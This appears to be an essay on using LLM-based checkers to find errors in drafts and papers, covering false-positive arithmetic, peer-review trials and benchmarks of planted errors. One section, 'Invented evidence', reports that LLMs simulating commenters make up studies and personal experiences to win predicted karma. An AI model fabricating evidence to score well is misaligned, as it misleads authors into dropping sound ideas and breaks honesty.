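The basic case for running an automated checker on a draft is that errors are easiest to fix before anyone else has read it. Once a post is public, readers may repeat an error, build on it, or spend an evening writing a rebuttal. The basic case against is that the author may lose more time to false positives than catching the real errors justifies.

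### What a check can offer an author

Automated reviews are fast and cheap even at a large scale. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

Careful human readers are scarce. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) suggests, from its author's experience, that few referees in economic theory read the proofs. Most blog posts have no referee. Even reviewed papers contain simple mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. It found that one paper from a 2018 conference gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs, about a hundred times the correct figure.

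Authors on the EA Forum and LessWrong can also ask Justis, a professional editor, for free feedback on anything from typos to whether a post makes sense. The EA Forum offers this to users with at least 200 karma (points from other users' votes), and Justis aims to reply within about a day. Newer users can write to the forum's staff, who may be slower and less detailed. Justis finds LLMs pretty bad at catching subtler inconsistencies and thinks good human editors are still better, but admits to having an obvious interest in the answer. Justis suggests trying both. Running the LLM first makes sense because it leaves the editor fewer typos to fix.

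The writer Gwern had a more ambitious idea after a conversation in August 2024 about how LessWrong could use LLMs. Gwern thought that generic requests for criticism produced feedback too flattering or obvious to be much use. In *Virtual Comments*, an LLM instead simulates particular LessWrong users and writes the comments they might leave on a draft. If an LLM can predict someone's objection, the author may as well address it before posting. The LLM also predicts each comment's karma, and the software discards comments with low predicted scores, because Gwern would rather waste money on computing than waste the author's time. RoastMyPost made the opposite choice at launch. The simulated comments disappear when the author publishes.

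### The arithmetic of false positives

Most claims in a decent draft are true, so a checker has many more chances to raise a false positive than to catch an error. Let p be the share of claims that are false, s the checker's recall, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

Precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical set of 40 posts, 100 of the 2,000 claims (5%) are false. A checker with 75% recall catches 75 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 1,900 true claims, it adds 190 false positives, and its precision is 75/265, or about 28%. If it flags only 2% of the true claims, it adds 38 false positives, and its precision rises to about 66%.

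The table varies the same hypothetical inputs.

| False claims (p) | Recall (s) | True claims flagged (f) | Precision | Flags per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 10% | 28% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 75% | 2% | 66% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 75% | 10% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 75% | 10% | 7% | 14.2 |

Cutting false positives helps a great deal, but even perfect recall barely helps. The last two rows show that a checker will be much less precise for careful writers than for careless ones, even if it works equally well on both.

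A 5% error rate is plausible for some kinds of text. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests a tool for checking peer reviews, found factual errors in 4.8% of the comments in a set of reviews. The tool's flags marked errors two to three times as often as random flags would, which implies that only about 10% to 14% of its flags were correct.

Whether low precision matters depends on how long a flag takes to judge. At one minute per flag, an author using a checker with 28% precision spends about three and a half minutes for each real error found. That is worthwhile for a wrong number in the main argument, but not for a debatable choice of word. If the author has to read a source to judge each flag, and this takes ten minutes, each real error takes about 35 minutes to find. The checker is worth using when precision multiplied by the value of fixing an error exceeds the value of the time spent judging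 one flag. This assumes that the author judges the flags correctly and keeps reading them. The checker is most useful on the first run, because a second run tends to repeat the false positives after the author has fixed the errors it can find.

Some checkers do much better than 28%. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of their checker's flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They asked the checker only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and used a second LLM to remove false positives. The figure may be somewhat too high, because they judged the flags themselves and chose papers in which the checker had already flagged a potentially serious mistake. Its recall was 60% on 90 errors they planted in their own papers. If 5% of the statements in a paper were wrong, a checker with that recall would reach 83% precision only if it flagged about 0.6% of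 the correct statements.

Accuracy also depends on the type of check. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program that checks manuscripts, found 67 of 68 planted broken citations and cross-references with no false positives. But when an LLM judged 379 of the program's top findings on real papers, it rated 14% true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false findings came from searching for references by title.

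### What people did with the feedback

The largest experiments measured whether people changed their text, which is easier to count than whether they corrected an error.

One of them gave feedback to reviewers for ICLR 2025, an AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews to receive optional suggestions from an LLM system. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, and they adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions. The system flagged vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. It did not check the papers for errors, and their acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial is good evidence that busy experts will act on suggestions from an LLM, but it provides little evidence about fact-checking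 a draft.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly selected half of 31,020 preprints from early 2024 and emailed their authors a link to LLM feedback. Over the next month, those papers averaged 0.044 new versions each, compared with 0.039 for the control papers. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about five extra revisions per 1,000 papers. Some authors presumably never opened the link, which would dilute the effect. But the control group got no email, so a reminder of the paper may explain part of the increase. A new version could also fix an error, add one or only improve the title, so the number of revisions doesn't measure how much the papers improved.

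The effect was clearest among authors who probably had the fewest colleagues to ask for feedback. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers with no author in an English-speaking country and by 18.9% for authors early in their careers. Wang and colleagues found no clear effect for authors in English-speaking countries or for those with longer careers. This supports the claim that automated feedback helps most where human feedback is hard to get, although the LLMs were from 2024.

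Google has tested feedback on papers just before submission, the stage when RoastMyPost's users would want it. Its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reviewed over 4,700 papers for the conferences STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). Only the papers' authors saw the results. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of these authors.

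| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Had a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments | not reported | 31% |

The first row measures satisfaction, and the last two come closer to measuring improvement. All of them rely on self-reports from the minority of authors who answered, with no control group. The numbers also vary somewhat between reports. Jayaram and colleagues say that 90.7% of the ICML authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful, whereas *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3%, from 869 responses.

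Some of the errors that the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found were serious. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes a STOC author whose proof was "entirely incorrect" because of a simple bug that had gone unnoticed for months. Nearly all the STOC respondents wanted to use PAT again, although only a little over half thought its feedback was mostly factual. This may be because authors will put up with many wrong comments to save a proof. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered PAT to their own authors.

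### A specialised tool or a direct request

Researchers can measure recall more directly by testing checkers on known errors. Several did so in 2026, comparing specialised tools with a plain request to a general model.

Jayaram and colleagues used part of SPOT, a collection of papers whose authors later corrected or retracted them. The other researchers planted errors in papers themselves. Litvak used psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026); Nguyen, Hao and colleagues used papers from eight fields (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026); and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues used astrophysics and machine learning papers (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The percentages below are shares of the known errors that each system found.

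| Test | Direct request to a model | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Jayaram and colleagues: 29 real errors in equations and proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.2% | PAT 89.7% |
| Litvak: 100 errors, psychology | GPT-5.5 71% | Refine.ink 57%, Reviewer3 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: 24 papers, eight fields | GPT-5.5 59.8% | OpenAIReview 71.6%, Reviewer3 26.5% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues: 177 errors, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 60.5% (short prompt), 61.3% (long prompt) | Skepthical 70.6% |
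| Zubeldia and colleagues: 180 errors, machine learning | GPT-5.5 63.9% (short prompt), 81.1% (long prompt) | Skepthical 76.7% |

A specialised tool can clearly outperform general models, but being specialised isn't enough. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 did for 30 cents, though it caught some that the general models missed. Reviewer3 did badly in both tests that included it, partly because it reports only a few high-priority problems. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter version of the long prompt, its results were statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's in both fields.

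The tools that beat the same model working alone handled context more carefully than RoastMyPost did at launch. OpenAIReview goes through a paper one passage at a time, but gives the model the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. It improved most at detecting false claims and flawed experiments, and hardly at all at detecting small equation errors, which a model can spot without the rest of the paper. PAT also divides a paper into segments but gives each reviewing agent the full paper as background. By contrast, the tool coarse, which reviews sections in parallel, found fewer errors than a direct request to the same model, for every model that Nguyen and colleagues tested both ways.

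Weaker models seem to benefit more from these extra steps. OpenAIReview added 24.8 percentage points to the recall of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, and 11.8 to that of GPT-5.5. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an older model, at naming fallacies in climate news from 18% to 78% by having it consider counterarguments, explanations and goals first. Extra steps can also make results worse. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), one prompt with a clear rubric beat more elaborate methods, though the task was grading rather than finding errors.

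None of these studies tested RoastMyPost or used blog posts. RoastMyPost's launch results with Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of what current models can do, and Litvak points out that developers have upgraded several models even since these tests. To find faults in reasoning, an author with access to a strong current model should probably start by giving it the whole draft and a detailed prompt. RoastMyPost's clearest remaining advantages are the checks that run on ordinary code and the comments placed next to the text.

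High recall can still come with a lot of noise. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not check them. Zubeldia and colleagues used LLM judges to check for false positives and found that fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. The rate was much higher for flags on mathematics, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted on only 2.5% of its comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. False positives were the most common reason for a vote against.

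### Verdicts that change between runs

An LLM may flag a sentence on one run and pass it on the next, or change its verdict because the prompt uses different words. Gooen suggests "opinion fuzzing", asking the same question many times with different models, wordings and simulated points of view, then studying how the answers vary. Twenty wordings, five models and four points of view make 400 queries. If 390 of the answers agree, the wording hardly matters. If they split evenly, the author knows not to put much weight on any one of them.

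Combining answers from several checkers could also remove false positives. For example, an author could run three checkers like the earlier hypothetical one, which has 75% recall and flags 10% of true claims, and read only the flags on which at least two agree. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, the share of true claims flagged falls from 10% to 2.8%, recall rises to 84%, and precision rises from 28% to 61%. If all three make the same mistakes, precision stays at 28%, and their agreement makes the false positives look more convincing.

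Different language models share some errors, but using several can still catch more than using one. Gooen acknowledges that models share training data and therefore errors, so they can agree closely on a wrong answer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers in Nature journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Litvak found that running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but pooling all the general models raised the number caught from 71 to 91 out of 100.

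An author who keeps every flag from repeated runs also collects the false positives. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. After ten runs, the author has about 100 items to read and can expect one critical error among them.

### Invented evidence

Gwern's simulated comments had a problem with fabricated evidence. Popular LessWrong comments often contain strong evidence, such as a study or personal experience, so an LLM that aims for high karma tends to make some up. Gwern imagines a simulated Gwern replying to a new idea with "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" Such a comment would be very valuable if it were real, but an invented one might persuade the author to drop a good idea.

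Gwern saw no obvious fix, though restricting the comments to reasoning and existing publications would help. Making the software look up its sources is another partial fix. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the papers too, but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seems better. Authors can protect themselves by ignoring any evidence in a comment that doesn't come with a source they can open.

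### Hedged and uniform prose

A checker that keeps flagging strong claims gives the author a reason to add "may" and "arguably" until the flags stop. Automated critique can also push an author to remove hedges, as it did with the philosopher whose hedges the evaluators disliked. Either way, the text moves towards what the checker accepts. Justis warns that LLMs' suggestions for clearer wording often change the meaning and almost always pull the prose towards the LLM's own style.

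Some evidence suggests that automated feedback has a lasting effect on how people write. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, authors who had previously used little LLM text later used slightly more if they had received the feedback. LLM text made up an estimated 15.0% of their later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group. Wang and colleagues also worry that criticism will become more uniform if many researchers rely on similar models, and the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured makes this concern reasonable.

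The risk is smaller with a tool that comments on a passage and leaves the rewriting to the author. Automated comments can also add variety when they supplement human ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

### Checkers as gates and badges

An author can easily ignore a private comment. But if a clean result is required for publishing or earns a badge, every false positive becomes an obstacle, and the easiest way past it may be to weaken or delete a true claim. Current systems are particularly bad at catching deletions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, including the removal of a statement that the paper had reported all its measures and exclusions.

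Requiring drafts to pass automated review is even less effective when the verdict on the same draft varies between runs. Suppose a flawed draft has a 20% chance of passing on any one run. If the runs are independent, an author who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of passing at least once.

Even private checks affect readers. Jayaram and colleagues point out that authors who remove obvious mistakes can make a weak paper look stronger, so reviewers have to work harder to see its deeper problems. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) treats private feedback as the least authoritative form of automated evaluation, and AI reviews inside the official process as a step up. AAAI took that step cautiously, with AI reviews that gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the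 paper.

An organisation that wants a gate anyway could limit the number of runs, publish the flags with the author's replies, and leave the decision to a person. It could also restrict the gate to checks with very few false positives, such as those for broken citations. Authors can pass these checks without changing their argument.
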